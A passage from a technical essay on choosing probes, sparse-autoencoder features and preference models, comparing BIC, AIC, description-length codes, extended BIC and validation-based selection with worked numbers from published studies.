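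Code length was also less sensitive than accuracy to the choice of probe. Voita and Titov tried ten combinations of depth and width at layer 0. Accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of them, while both codes were shorter for the real tags in all ten. For the real tags, the accuracy ranking of layers 1 and 2 changed with the random seed, but both codes were clearly shorter at layer 1.

Some of this advantage is only a matter of scale. In another experiment, Voita and Titov replaced the weights above ELMo's embedding layer with random ones. At layer 1, the online code for part of speech grew by half, from 192 to 294 kilobits, while accuracy fell from 97.8% to 95.7%. But that fall in accuracy means the error rate nearly doubled, from 2.2% to 4.3%, so comparing error rates would also have shown a large difference. The variational and online codes can also disagree. For coreference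 (deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing), the variational code at layer 2 was slightly shorter for the random network than for the trained one (54.3 kilobits against 56.8), although the trained network had higher accuracy and a shorter online code.

### What BIC would charge for the same probe

The ELMo probe has 1,024 × 1,000 + 1,000 × 1,000 + 1,000 × 45 = 2,069,000 weights, ignoring about 2,000 biases. With 950,028 labels, BIC's penalty is ½ log₂ n = 9.9 bits per weight, or 20.5 million bits in total. That is more than 200 times the total length of the online code for the real tags at layer 1. Sending the labels without a probe would take only 5.2 million bits, so a uniform guess over 45 tags would score better on BIC than a probe that is right 97.5% of the time. Even for the pruned probe, which has about 40,000 weights, the penalty would be 397 kilobits, more than four times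 the total length of the variational code.

This is surprising at first, because BIC and these codes have a common origin. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) explains that for a sufficiently regular model with k parameters, the Bayesian, two-part and online code lengths all exceed the model's minimum negative log-likelihood by (k/2) log n plus a constant (on average, for the online code). In the online code, the logarithm comes from summing the extra loss on each example. After i examples, the fitted parameters lose about k/(2i) nats more than the best parameters on the next one, and these losses add up to about (k/2) ln n over n examples.

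For the ELMo probe, this formula predicts a loss of 1.6 bits per label even at the end of the data. The online code averages only 0.10 bits per label, including the early blocks, which take more bits. The formula fails because it assumes that the data determine every weight separately. BIC's 9.9 bits per weight is roughly what the variational code uses for a weight known to within 0.001, and the data leave most of the probe's weights far less certain than that.

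Voita and Titov interpret the online code length minus the final probe's loss on its training data as the code length of the model. This was only an intuition at first, because the online code encodes only labels, not weights. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) partly justifies it. The paper proves that if the final network fits its training data almost perfectly, this difference is, on average, at least as large as the description length of the trained weights, under a code suited to the weights the training procedure tends to produce. On two sets of labelled images, the difference also had a correlation above 0.9 with the gap between training and test error. However, the proof gives only an upper bound on the weights' description length, and a probe with strong weight decay may not fit its training data closely enough for the proof to apply.

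### Where researchers still use these codes

Researchers still use description-length probes, mainly to study representations. In *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models*, Astrach and Pinter (2025) trained small transformers to inflect words in seven languages and tested which features of speech sounds the models had learned. They reported the length of a uniform code divided by the length of the online code, so a higher score means better compression. When they shuffled the labels as a control, every score fell below 1, meaning the online code was longer than the uniform one. This can happen because a probe that has fitted noise assigns high probability to wrong labels in the next block, and each such error adds many bits to the code.

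*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses description-length probes in its study of explanations that mark the important parts of a model's input. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) applies the online code to fine-tuned networks because the code needs no complexity penalty and the networks' parameter count is an unclear guide to their complexity.

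A short code shows that a probe can easily extract a property, but the network may not use that property. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026), a study of a forecasting model, therefore combines the online code and a control task with a search for causal evidence. It uses LEACE, a method that transforms the activations so that no linear probe can recover the property. If the model uses the property, removing it should change the model's output.

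### Bayesian evidence for probes

In *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021) used the marginal likelihood, which BIC approximates and which they call the evidence. They calculated it for probes with different numbers of layers and strengths of weight decay. Weight decay corresponds to a bell-shaped prior centred on zero, and stronger decay means a narrower prior. For each representation, they looked for the probe with the highest evidence, then compared representations by those highest values. A representation that needs a nonlinear probe can therefore be compared fairly with one that needs only a linear probe.

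They approximated the evidence by Laplace's method, as in the derivation of BIC, but kept the terms that BIC drops. Let δ be the strength of weight decay and μᵢ the curvature of the misfit (minus the log-likelihood, summed over all examples) in the i-th direction. In the simplest case, with one δ for all the weights,

ln evidence ≈ ℓ(θ̂) − (δ/2)‖θ̂‖² − ½ Σ ln(1 + μᵢ/δ),

where θ̂ is the setting fitted with weight decay and ‖θ̂‖² is the sum of its squared weights. A direction in which μᵢ is far below δ adds almost nothing to the last term. If every μᵢ grew in proportion to n, the last term would approach BIC's (k/2) ln n plus a constant.

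In an invented example, a linear probe has 4,096 weights, 2,000 balanced labels and δ = 10. Twenty directions have a curvature of 1,000, 200 have a curvature of 10, and the remaining 3,876 have a curvature of 0.1. The last term is then about 135 nats, of which the 3,876 flat directions contribute only 19. BIC's penalty would be about 15,600 nats, while the most that any probe could gain over random guessing is 1,386. Of the scores that people have applied to probes, this one is closest to BIC. It has the same target and uses the same approximation, and differs only in replacing the assumption that every weight adds the same penalty.

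Immer and colleagues tested it on 28 tasks, including part of speech, tense and case in six languages, grammatical relations between words, and four tasks on whole sentences. Studies that compared representations by accuracy had sometimes found random ones as good as trained ones, but when they were compared by evidence, a random representation never beat a pretrained one. The best probe for random representations was always linear, probably because a probe on them can do no better than predict the most common label. For pretrained representations, the best probe was usually nonlinear in tasks on words and grammatical relations, but linear in two of the four sentence tasks. On those two tasks, the pretrained representations scored barely higher than random ones, so the probes there may also have learned little beyond the most common label.

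The evidence was also useful for setting weight decay. In two German tasks, a linear probe on BERT (a language model from 2018) overfitted when weight decay was weak, and its evidence also fell. When Immer and colleagues gave each weight of a linear probe its own decay strength, the procedure pushed a large group of weights almost to zero. So a linear probe can be too complex, even though people often choose one for its simplicity.

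As with large networks, the evidence gives early predictions as much weight as late ones, and so does the online code. This helps researchers, because how quickly a probe learns is a sign of how clearly the network represents the property. But a developer who already has 950,000 labels doesn't benefit from a probe's ability to do well with only 950.

Voita and Titov's ten probe settings at ELMo's layer 1 illustrate the difference. Probes with a single hidden layer of 100 or 250 units tied for the shortest online code, 87 kilobits, with accuracies of 97.6% and 97.5% respectively. The most accurate probe, at 97.8%, had two hidden layers of 500 units and a code of 93 kilobits. These differences in accuracy are hardly larger than those between random seeds, but a developer would still have no reason to choose by code length.

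### Linear or nonlinear

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, the most extensive recent comparison, Li and Subramani (2025) probed every layer of 25 language models, from BERT to models with 8 billion parameters. They tested for two properties of a word: its lexeme, which is the base form ("walk" for "walked"), and its inflection, such as past tense or plural. They used a linear probe and a nonlinear probe with a single hidden layer of 64 units, and repeated each test with random labels to measure selectivity, which is how much more accurate a probe is on the real labels. The linear probe was usually more selective. The main exception was Turkish, where several models had higher selectivity with the nonlinear probe.

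The individual results for English show why this finding is not enough to choose a probe for a detector. Each cell gives the linear probe's result, then the nonlinear probe's.

| Model and layer | Property | Accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, middle | Inflection | .974 / .977 | .482 / .414 |
| Llama-3-8B, middle | Lexeme | .796 / .857 | .146 / .079 |
| Llama-3-8B, last | Lexeme | .749 / .568 | .117 / .060 |
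| Qwen2.5-1.5B, middle | Inflection | .959 / .956 | .589 / .647 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, middle | Lexeme | .610 / .901 | .117 / .096 |

In the middle layer of Llama-3-8B, the nonlinear probe was 6 points more accurate on lexemes than the linear probe, but less selective. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on random labels. Accuracy on random labels rose from 65% to 78%, so the nonlinear probe improved more at memorising than at identifying lexemes. Li and Subramani reasonably conclude that some of its extra accuracy comes from memorisation, which makes the extra accuracy weaker evidence about the network. A developer who wanted to identify lexemes would still prefer the more accurate probe, and in the middle layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B the nonlinear probe is 29 points more accurate.

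At the last layer of Llama-3-8B, the linear probe identified lexemes far more accurately than the nonlinear probe. The nonlinear probe's hidden layer compresses thousands of activations into 64 numbers, which may be too few to distinguish so many lexemes. The difference in accuracy may therefore come from that design rather than from nonlinearity. For inflection, the two probes were almost equally accurate in both models.

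The best evidence on deployed monitors is still the work of Kramár and colleagues on Gemini, where an attention probe clearly beat the averaging linear probe. The attention probe's advantage may come from how it combines tokens rather than from a nonlinear boundary at any single token. As of 2026, linear probes still match nonlinear ones on some properties, but developers can't assume this for a new property. Both kinds take little compute to train, so a developer can compare them on held-out data.

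### Choosing the layer

AIC and BIC don't help in choosing a layer. All the layers of a typical language model have the same width, so linear probes at different layers receive the same penalty, and the criteria compare only how well they fit the training data. If a probe has more weights than there are training examples, this comparison usually fails too, because a probe at almost any layer can separate the training labels perfectly.

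Bernardelle, Mohtadi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal*, show how researchers now make this choice. They trained logistic probes on the activations of six models with 4 to 9 billion parameters to predict whether a document is relevant to a search query. For every layer, they tried 13 strengths of weight decay, from 0.0001 to 100, so a model with 32 layers had 416 candidate probes. They chose the layer and strength by agreement with human labels on a validation set, then evaluated the chosen probe once on a test set.

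They also kept all documents for a query in the same part of the data, as *ESSI* did with the patches of an image. Their English test collection had more than 11,000 labelled documents but only 54 queries, so treating documents as independent examples would have greatly overstated the amount of data.

Bernardelle and colleagues found that probes whose layer was chosen on validation data did almost as well as probes from the layer that turned out best on the test data. They compared the two for six models and three definitions of relevance, measuring agreement by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Across these 18 comparisons, the average difference in kappa was 0.013, less than the typical variation between parts of the data. The real loss is probably smaller still, because the layer that looks best on the test data does so partly by luck. The best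 layers were mostly in the second half of the network.

A developer should also check whether the probe does better than asking the model directly. Llama-3.1-8B's written judgements had a kappa of 0.185 under the broadest definition of relevance, while the probe on its activations had 0.346. For Qwen2.5-7B, the written judgements were slightly better than the probe, at 0.381 against 0.354.

### An AIC for a regularised probe

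A small change makes AIC usable for a linear probe with weight decay. Suppose the probe maximises the log-likelihood minus (δ/2) times the sum of its squared weights. In the unpenalised case, noise in the training labels shifts the fitted weights enough to overstate the fit by one nat in each direction. Weight decay adds δ to the curvature μᵢ, so the same noise shifts the weights less, and the overstatement in the i-th direction shrinks to μᵢ/(μᵢ + δ) nats. The total, k_eff, is MacKay's effective number of parameters with the decay strength δ as its constant. For logistic regression, the calculation takes four steps:

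1. Fit the probe and record the probability pᵢ that it gives to the positive label for each training example.
2. Compute the matrix H = XᵀWX, where X holds the activations, with one row per example, and W is a diagonal matrix with the values pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).
3. Find the eigenvalues μᵢ of H and add up μᵢ/(μᵢ + δ). An intercept without weight decay adds one.
4. Score the probe by −2ℓ + 2k_eff, where ℓ is its training log-likelihood without the weight-decay term.

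The invented probe with 4,096 weights and 2,000 labels shows the effect. For simplicity, the table uses fixed curvatures, and its training log-likelihoods are plausible assumed values, one for each strength of weight decay.

| δ | Training log-likelihood | Effective parameters | Score with k_eff | Ordinary AIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −250 | 554 | 1,608 | 8,692 |
| 10 | −420 | 158 | 1,156 | 9,032 |
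| 100 | −560 | 40 | 1,200 | 9,312 |

Ordinary AIC adds the same 8,192 to every row, so it selects the weakest decay, which fits the training data best. It also ranks coin-tossing, which scores 2,773, above all three probes. The corrected score selects δ = 10 and ranks all three probes above coin-tossing.

The effective count can also differ between layers of the same width. If the activations in one layer vary mainly along a few directions, a probe there has fewer effective parameters at the same δ. The value of δ doesn't show how strongly weight decay constrains a probe unless the effective count is calculated, because activations differ so much in size. Li and Subramani found activation values of up to about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, but no more than 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. A δ that barely affects a probe on one model may strongly penalize a probe on the other.

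AIC still requires independent examples and roughly correct probabilities. It also requires the effective parameter count to be small compared with the number of labels. In the example, the effective count is 28% of the number of labels at δ = 1, which is already high enough to make the classical approximations unreliable, and 8% at δ = 10. A probe that relies on early stopping has no explicit δ to put into the formula.

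With 20,000 labels, a validation split is the simpler choice. Holding out 4,000 leaves 16,000 for training and measures an accuracy of 90% with a standard error of about half a percentage point. With 300 labels, a held-out set of 60 has a standard error of nearly 4 points, too large to separate most candidates. The corrected score is then more attractive, but tenfold cross-validation also uses nearly every label for training and needs no effective count. The corrected score, with k_eff in place of k, is therefore most useful for checking the gap between training and held-out fit. In the example, the predicted gap at δ = 10 is 158/2,000, or about 0.08 nats per example. A much larger gap in cross-validation would suggest that the examples are not independent or that the probe's probabilities are wrong.

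## Choosing a few features from a very large pool

A probe on 4,096 activations may detect a property well without showing which of them matter. Someone who wants to inspect a detector, or check it for accidental clues, would prefer a classifier built on ten or twenty features with known meanings. Choosing those features is the modern task closest to Pedersen's. The chosen model is small, and logistic regression with twenty weights and a thousand labels meets most of the conditions behind AIC and BIC. But the pool of candidates is much larger than in Pedersen's searches, which had at most 36 links to choose from.

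Sparse autoencoders, which turn activations into long lists of features, now supply tens of thousands of candidates. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) uses lists of roughly 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million features.

### Useless features that pass by chance

Suppose we have 1,000 labelled examples and an autoencoder with 65,536 features, which are independent of each other and unrelated to the label. We test each feature alone, using twice the gain in log-likelihood as the test statistic. For each feature, this statistic behaves like the square of a standard normal variable.

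AIC accepts a feature if the statistic exceeds 2, which happens by chance for 15.7% of useless features. BIC accepts it if the statistic exceeds ln 1,000, or 6.9, which happens by chance for 0.86% of them. So about 10,300 useless features pass AIC and about 560 pass BIC.

Both thresholds were derived for a single comparison, and they work as intended there. With 36 useless links of one parameter each and Pedersen's 2,100 sentences, AIC would let through about six on average and BIC 0.2, so BIC's threshold was adequate for a pool of that size. More labels hardly help with the larger pool, because BIC's threshold grows only with the logarithm of n. It would take about 130 million labels to bring the expected number of false passes below one.

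A forward search has the same weakness. At each step it adds the best remaining feature, and the best of 65,536 useless features typically has a statistic of nearly 19. A search guided by BIC would therefore keep adding useless features long after it had found the real ones.

### A charge for the size of the pool

Chen and Chen (2008), in *Extended Bayesian information criteria for model selection with large model spaces*, proposed a penalty that also depends on how many models were available. For a model with k features from a pool of p, the extended BIC is

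EBIC = −2ℓ + k ln n + 2γ ln C(p, k),

where C(p, k) is the number of different subsets of size k, and γ is a constant between 0 and 1 that the user sets. With γ = 0 it is ordinary BIC. With γ = 1, the first feature must have a statistic above 6.9 + 2 ln 65,536 = 29.1, and the expected number of false passes in the example falls from 560 to about 0.005. With γ = 0.5 the threshold is 18.0 and the expected number is 1.4.

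The extra term corrects for the prior in ordinary BIC. Chen and Chen explain in *Tournament Screening cum EBIC for Feature Selection with High Dimensional Feature Spaces* that ordinary BIC treats every subset as equally probable before the data arrive. The example has 65,536 subsets of one feature and 2.1 billion subsets of two, so this prior makes a subset size of two about 33,000 times as probable as a size of one. Setting γ = 1 gives every subset size the same total probability. The extra term can also be read as a description length. Naming one feature out of 65,536 takes 16 bits, or 11.1 nats, and the test statistic doubles log-likelihoods, so the term for one feature is 22.2.

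If p grows like n raised to the power κ, the extended BIC finds the true subset in the long run when γ is greater than 1 − 1/(2κ). In the example κ is 1.6, which suggests a γ of at least 0.69. Ordinary BIC may fail once the pool grows as fast as the square root of n, which is about 32 features for 1,000 labels. Foygel and Drton (2011) proved the extended BIC result for logistic regression with randomly varying features in *Bayesian model choice and information criteria in sparse generalized linear models*. Their proof assumes that a small true subset exists and that none of its weights is too close to zero, which is doubtful for most properties a probe detects.

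They also tested the criteria on real email, where the task was to separate spam from legitimate messages. They used 57 real features and many fake ones, made by shuffling the real features' values among the messages. They generated candidate models with the lasso, a regression that penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values and so sets many weights to exactly zero. The results below are averages over 100 repetitions with 600 messages and 1,368 features.

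| Method of choice | Real features found | Fakes among the features kept |
|---|---|---|
| BIC | 33.5% | 19.8% |
| Extended BIC, γ = 0.25 | 22.4% | 2.8% |
| Extended BIC, γ = 0.5 | 16.6% | 0% |
| Tenfold cross-validation | 38.2% | 59.5% |

Cross-validation was the worst at excluding fake features, but like AIC, it is meant to produce accurate predictions. The table doesn't show which method would have made the best spam filter.

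The stricter threshold can reject informative features that are rarely active, as most autoencoder features are. Suppose half of the 1,000 examples are harmful, and one feature is active on just ten examples, all of them harmful. Its statistic is 14, which is enough for BIC but less than half of what the extended BIC requires at γ = 1. To pass, the feature would need to be active on 21 harmful examples and no harmless ones. Missing such features is a reasonable tradeoff for a researcher who wants a reliable list, but it may not be for a developer who wants to catch harmful requests.

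### Recovering the right variables

In the simulations with six candidate variables described earlier, Xu and colleagues could score every subset. They also ran a harder version with 50 candidates, 25 of them real. Fifty candidates have about 10¹⁵ subsets, so they searched with a genetic algorithm, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse model so it can escape a dead end. They compared this with a stepwise search, which adds and removes one variable at a time, and with the sequence of models that the lasso produces. They varied the sample size from 50 to 6,400, the correlation between variables from 0 to 0.9 and the strength of the effects over three levels, with 100 simulated data sets for each combination. Linear, logistic and Poisson regression led to the same conclusions.

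BIC with the genetic algorithm was the most reliable way to recover exactly the right 25 variables. AIC with the same search almost never did so, and about 13% of the variables it kept were useless. Both AIC results follow from its 15.7% chance of accepting each useless variable. If there are 25 of them, about four will pass on average, and all 25 will be rejected only 1.4% of the time. The lasso with cross-validation did worse, as around 30% of the variables it chose were useless even in the largest samples.

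Finding the real variables took far less data than excluding all the others. With strong effects and no correlation, every method found nearly all the real variables by about 200 observations, but BIC needed roughly 3,200 to select exactly the right set. With weak effects, even 6,400 observations were not enough.

BIC's success here doesn't carry over to a pool of 65,536. Half of the 50 candidates were real, so BIC had only 25 useless ones to reject. Xu and colleagues did not test the extended BIC, which is designed for pools where nearly all candidates are useless.

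### Correlated features

Real autoencoder features are correlated. Correlation among useless features doesn't change how many pass on average, but it makes the false passes cluster, with none in one sample and hundreds in another. The chance of at least one false pass is then lower than under independence, so the extended BIC is stricter than it needs to be.

Correlation between a useless feature and a real one causes more trouble. If the real feature has a test statistic of 100, a useless feature that has a correlation of 0.6 with it will have a statistic of about 36 when each is tested alone. That exceeds even the threshold of 29.1, and raising the threshold further would not reliably separate useless features from real ones. The remedy is to test features jointly, because a model that already contains the real feature gains nothing from the useless one except by chance. But a greedy search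 may pick the useless feature first when the two are nearly identical. In the simulations by Xu and colleagues, high correlation reduced the accuracy of BIC greatly when the lasso supplied the candidate models, and much less when the genetic algorithm supplied them.

A large pool also contains correlations that exist only in the sample. Among 65,536 independent features measured on 1,000 examples, the most strongly correlated pair will have a correlation of about 0.2. With 100 examples, the highest correlation will be about 0.56.

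Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, accounted for correlation between features by constructing a "knockoff" of each one, an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other features but no information about the label. The method then fits a lasso-type classifier to the features and their copies together, and scores each feature by the size of its weight minus the size of its copy's weight. A useless feature's score is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of strongly negative scores estimates the number of useless features with equally strong positive scores.

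Enkhbayar applied this method to 4,096 film-review sentences and the 512 most active of 32,768 features from a small Pythia model. With the share of false selections held to 10%, the method selected 129 features. For a selection of that size, the rule allows at most 11 features to have lost by a margin at least as wide as the smallest winning margin among the 129.

Enkhbayar's conclusion that about 75% of the 512 features are noise or spurious correlation goes too far. Failing the test isn't evidence that a feature is useless, and a lasso often keeps only one of several features that carry the same information. The knockoff test's guarantee is also approximate here, because Enkhbayar generated the copies from a normal distribution, whereas autoencoder features are usually zero. Still, the test estimates the share of false selections from the features' actual correlations, which the extended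 BIC can't do.

### The best of many on validation data

Held-out data make a parameter penalty unnecessary, but they leave selection luck, which grows with the number of candidates. If 200 probes all have a true accuracy of 0.90 and their errors on 500 validation examples are independent, the winner will appear to score about 0.937. (An exact binomial calculation gives 0.935.)

Feature selection is a more extreme case. On 500 balanced examples, the best of 65,536 useless one-feature classifiers would be right about 60% of the time by chance.

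*Falsifiable Compositional Reasoning in Time Series Forecasting* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for the size of this bias, σ√(2 ln M / n), where M is the number of candidates and σ is the standard deviation of a single example's score. For the 200 probes, the rule gives 0.044 instead of 0.037. Hu and Tang (2026) note in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that it is accurate only when M is very large. Even so, it shows that going from 200 candidates to 40,000 makes the bias only about 1.4 times as large, while cutting the validation set to a quarter of its size doubles it.

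Real candidates share many of their errors and differ in quality, both of which reduce the bias in the winner's score. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this bias for a public leaderboard that ranks 173 AI systems on 500 software tasks. They repeatedly drew 268 tasks at random, with replacement, ranked the systems again, and recorded how far each new winner's score exceeded its score on all 500. After rescaling for the smaller number of tasks, they estimated that the leaders' score of 79.2% was 0.9 percentage points too high and corrected it to 78.3%. Equally good systems with independent errors would have produced a bias of nearly 5 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. To check the method, they ranked systems on half of the tasks and scored them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's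 score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

Small validation sets do much worse when they are reused many times. Hu and Tang had language models rewrite their own instructions, keeping a new version whenever it scored higher on a fixed set of examples. By the end, the score on that set exceeded accuracy on held-out examples by 13 to 20 points with a set of 16 examples, and by 1 to 5 points with a set of 256.

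The standard remedy, a fresh test set, corrects the reported figure but doesn't improve the choice of features, and the set must be large enough to give precise estimates. With 64 fresh examples, Hu and Tang removed the average bias from their estimates of improvement, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

Nested validation is an alternative when labels are scarce. It sets aside one part of the data, carries out the entire selection on the rest, scores the result on the part set aside, and repeats this for each part. The features must be ranked inside this loop. Suppose the labels are random, and someone picks the 20 features from the pool of 65,536 that correlate most with 1,000 of them, and only then cross-validates a classifier on those features. The classifier will appear to be right about 70% of the time, because the selection used the labels in every test fold.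 With the ranking inside the loop, the estimate would be close to 50%.

A third remedy is a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates tried. For 200 probes it would be ln 200, or 5.3 nats of validation log-likelihood. The penalty is the same for every probe, so it doesn't affect which one ranks first, only whether that probe does well enough to replace a default chosen in advance. The extended BIC does affect the ranking, because its penalty depends on the size of the subset.

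### What autoencoder features add to a probe

Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes on autoencoder features with ordinary probes in 113 binary classification tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to recognising programming languages. Most of their experiments used layer 20 of the language model Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they ranked the features by the difference in average activation between the two classes, kept the top 16 or 128, and trained a logistic regression with a lasso penalty on them. The baselines were five kinds of classifier that don't use the autoencoder, including ordinary logistic regression on the activations.

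They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. To compare methods, they imitated a practitioner who has a set of methods and picks the one with the highest validation AUC for each task. They ran this procedure with and without the autoencoder probes and compared the test AUC of the methods it picked. They chose this over checking whether the best autoencoder probe could beat the baselines on test data, because if they tried many autoencoders, one would eventually win by chance.

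With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the procedure picked an autoencoder probe in 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test AUC fell slightly. The autoencoder features also brought no average improvement when there were few training examples or the classes were unbalanced. With mislabelled training data, where validation scores are unreliable, ordinary logistic regression did better in a direct comparison.

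Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment had small selection biases. They used test results, averaged over all tasks, to decide which autoencoders and feature counts to include, which would tend to favour the autoencoder probes. But adding several such probes gave the procedure more chances to pick one that was merely lucky on validation data. They therefore also compared the best autoencoder probe directly with the best baseline, and the baseline still performed better.

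Larger subsets generally predicted better, but the extended BIC penalizes them heavily. At γ = 1, its penalty for choosing 128 features out of 16,384 is about 745 nats, while a perfect classifier can gain only 710 nats over guessing on 1,024 balanced labels. The extended BIC would therefore reject every 128-feature probe in the study, however accurate. AIC's penalty would be 128 nats, one for each weight, so it could accept such a probe. Neither formula strictly applies to weights shrunk by regularization, but the gap between their penalties shows how much predictive accuracy someone may give up for a short and trustworthy list.

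Earlier work had reported an advantage for autoencoder features, and Kantamneni and colleagues traced part of it to weak baselines. Autoencoder probes that read only the last token beat the baselines 2.2% of the time. The share rose to 19.6% when the autoencoder probes used each feature's highest value over the whole prompt, then fell to 8.7% when the baselines also used the whole prompt, through an attention probe. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, argues that the favourable and unfavourable results need not contradict each other, because the studies differ in their features, classifiers, baselines and methods of combining tokens.

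Autoencoder features may still be useful when someone needs them quickly. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes a more favourable case, a toxicity detector that kept about 99% of its performance when its developers selected the features with a tenth of the original data. This shows that the selection was stable, but it compares the detector only with itself, so an ordinary probe might have done as well. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also trains probes on 20 randomly chosen active features, which is an easy way to check the selection step.

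When positive examples are very rare, there may be none to spare for validation. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes for spam and dishonesty with one to ten positive examples and hundreds or thousands of negative ones. They fixed most settings in advance, including the use of 1,024 autoencoder features, because Kantamneni and colleagues had found that gains tapered off at around 512. Borrowing a setting from other tasks uses no labels from the new task and avoids the risk of choosing a setting that does well on it by chance. Tyagi and Heimersheim also warn that ranking features by raw differences in activation can favour those with large values over those that separate the classes better. Rescaling the features first improves results when the subset has fewer than 32 features, the range that matters for a readable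 detector.

The reason for choosing a small subset was to make it readable, and the features did help Kantamneni and colleagues notice problems. In a task of predicting whether a person or ChatGPT had written a text, one feature reached an AUC of 0.82 although it responded mainly to full stops. ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop, while people's more often ended in a space. The researchers made the same discovery by looking at which tokens ordinary logistic regression scored highest.

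A feature that predicts a label may also have little to do with the behaviour the researcher is studying. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) examined 711 features that a classifier had kept for predicting a language model's mistakes on multiple-choice questions, and 95.5% of them failed a check for artefacts of the test format. Changing these features shifted the model's preferences between answers far more than changing other features did, but was not detectably better at turning wrong answers into right ones. A larger penalty for the size of the pool would probably not have removed these features, since it guards only against chance associations.

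## Choosing a reward model by its fit to preference data

Preference data contain real patterns that a designer may not want a reward model to learn, such as raters' preference for long answers. AIC and BIC measure how well a model predicts the raters, so a model can score better by learning an unwanted pattern. This problem is easiest to see in small preference models, where the formulas come closest to working as intended.

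### Models of people's choices

Economists have fitted small preference models since the 1970s to predict, for example, whether a commuter will drive or take the bus. In the logit model, each option's score is a weighted sum of its attributes, such as price and travel time. With two options, the probability of choosing one is the logistic function of its score minus the other's, as in a Bradley–Terry reward model with a linear head.

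Cao, Nock and Davis (2026), in *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making*, used BIC to compare four models of this kind. They surveyed 822 people, who each made 16 choices between two energy policies described by four attributes, such as the monthly electricity bill. For each person, Cao and colleagues trained the models on ten choices and tested them on the other six. The average BIC was 13.4 for both a neural network and a Gaussian process, 17.5 for the logit, and 20.1 for a model that replaces the logit's straight lines with smooth curves.

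These BIC scores rank the models by fit alone, because Cao and colleagues set k to the number of attributes for every model. A neural network with several hidden layers therefore received the same penalty as a logit with four weights. The logit also had no BIC for 642 of the 822 people, because it had given at least one choice a probability of exactly 0 or 1. The average of 17.5 describes only the other 180 people. Perfect separation is the likely cause of these extreme probabilities. A logit with four weights could fit ten choices perfectly about a quarter of the time even if the person chose at random, and more often if the person was consistent. On the six test choices, the logit and the neural network each most often predicted five or six correctly.

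Statisticians have also often used BIC to decide how many groups a data set contains, a question that also arises with preferences. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open-weight language models repeatedly compare every pair among 50 items on each of four tasks. The choices were often cyclic. In one set of moral dilemmas, for example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. Random noise around a single ranking could not explain how often these cycles occurred. Chawla and colleagues therefore fitted mixtures, in which each choice comes from one of several complete rankings. The mixtures predicted held-out choices better than a single ranking did.

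The study used a prior to determine the number of rankings instead of comparing BIC scores. On the moral dilemmas, the effective number ranged from one for Gemma 4 31B to nearly five for DeepSeek-R1 14B, although the method was less reliable at five in simulations. For human answers to the same dilemmas, the number was 2.6. BIC would have been a doubtful substitute, because mixtures are singular models and its penalty for an unneeded component is too large. The human figure matters for reward models because they usually fit one score to the choices of many raters with different tastes.

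### Length and style as features

A Bradley–Terry model can include features of the responses. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a common approach is to add a weighted sum of features to each item's own merit. This is useful for arenas, websites where people see answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. If β is a language model's strength, Δf is the difference between the two answers in feature f, and γ is that feature's weight, then

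P(A beats B) = logistic(β_A − β_B + Σ γ_f Δf).

*DSArena* (2026) uses a model of this form to rank language models on data analysis while allowing for a preference for one side of the screen. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) fits one to 137,113 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. The fit covers 116 language models and five formatting features and uses no regularisation, so it meets most of the conditions for AIC and BIC. The paper uses neither criterion, but its published intervals are enough for a rough calculation. The middle columns below give the increase in the odds of winning when an answer has one standard deviation more of the feature. The last column approximates twice the gain in log-likelihood from adding the feature to the other four. This must exceed 2 for AIC to favour adding the feature, and 11.8 for BIC.

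| Feature | Fitted alone | Fitted with the others | Approximate statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | 161 |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | 15 |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | 35 |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | 13 |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | 0.4 |

Both criteria would favor keeping the first four features and dropping code blocks. They would give different results for interactions, such as whether bold text matters more in an answer with headers. Adding all ten interactions between pairs of features gave a statistic of 60.6, which exceeds AIC's penalty of 20 but not BIC's penalty of 118. Zilinskas and colleagues left the interactions out because none was significant on its own after correction for multiple tests, and together they did not improve predictive accuracy. The total gain was only 0.0002 nats per vote.

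With enough data, AIC and BIC can both keep a parameter that has a very small effect. Suppose a data set has 80,000 independent pairs, and a single parameter gives a fixed bonus to the longer response. If the longer response wins a share 0.5 + d of the pairs, the parameter improves the log-likelihood by about 2d² nats per pair. AIC requires a total gain of 1 nat, so it keeps the parameter once the share reaches 50.25%, or 40,200 wins against 39,800. BIC requires 5.6 nats, or a share of 50.6%, which is about 40,475 wins. With 26 million pairs, BIC's threshold would be 50.04%.

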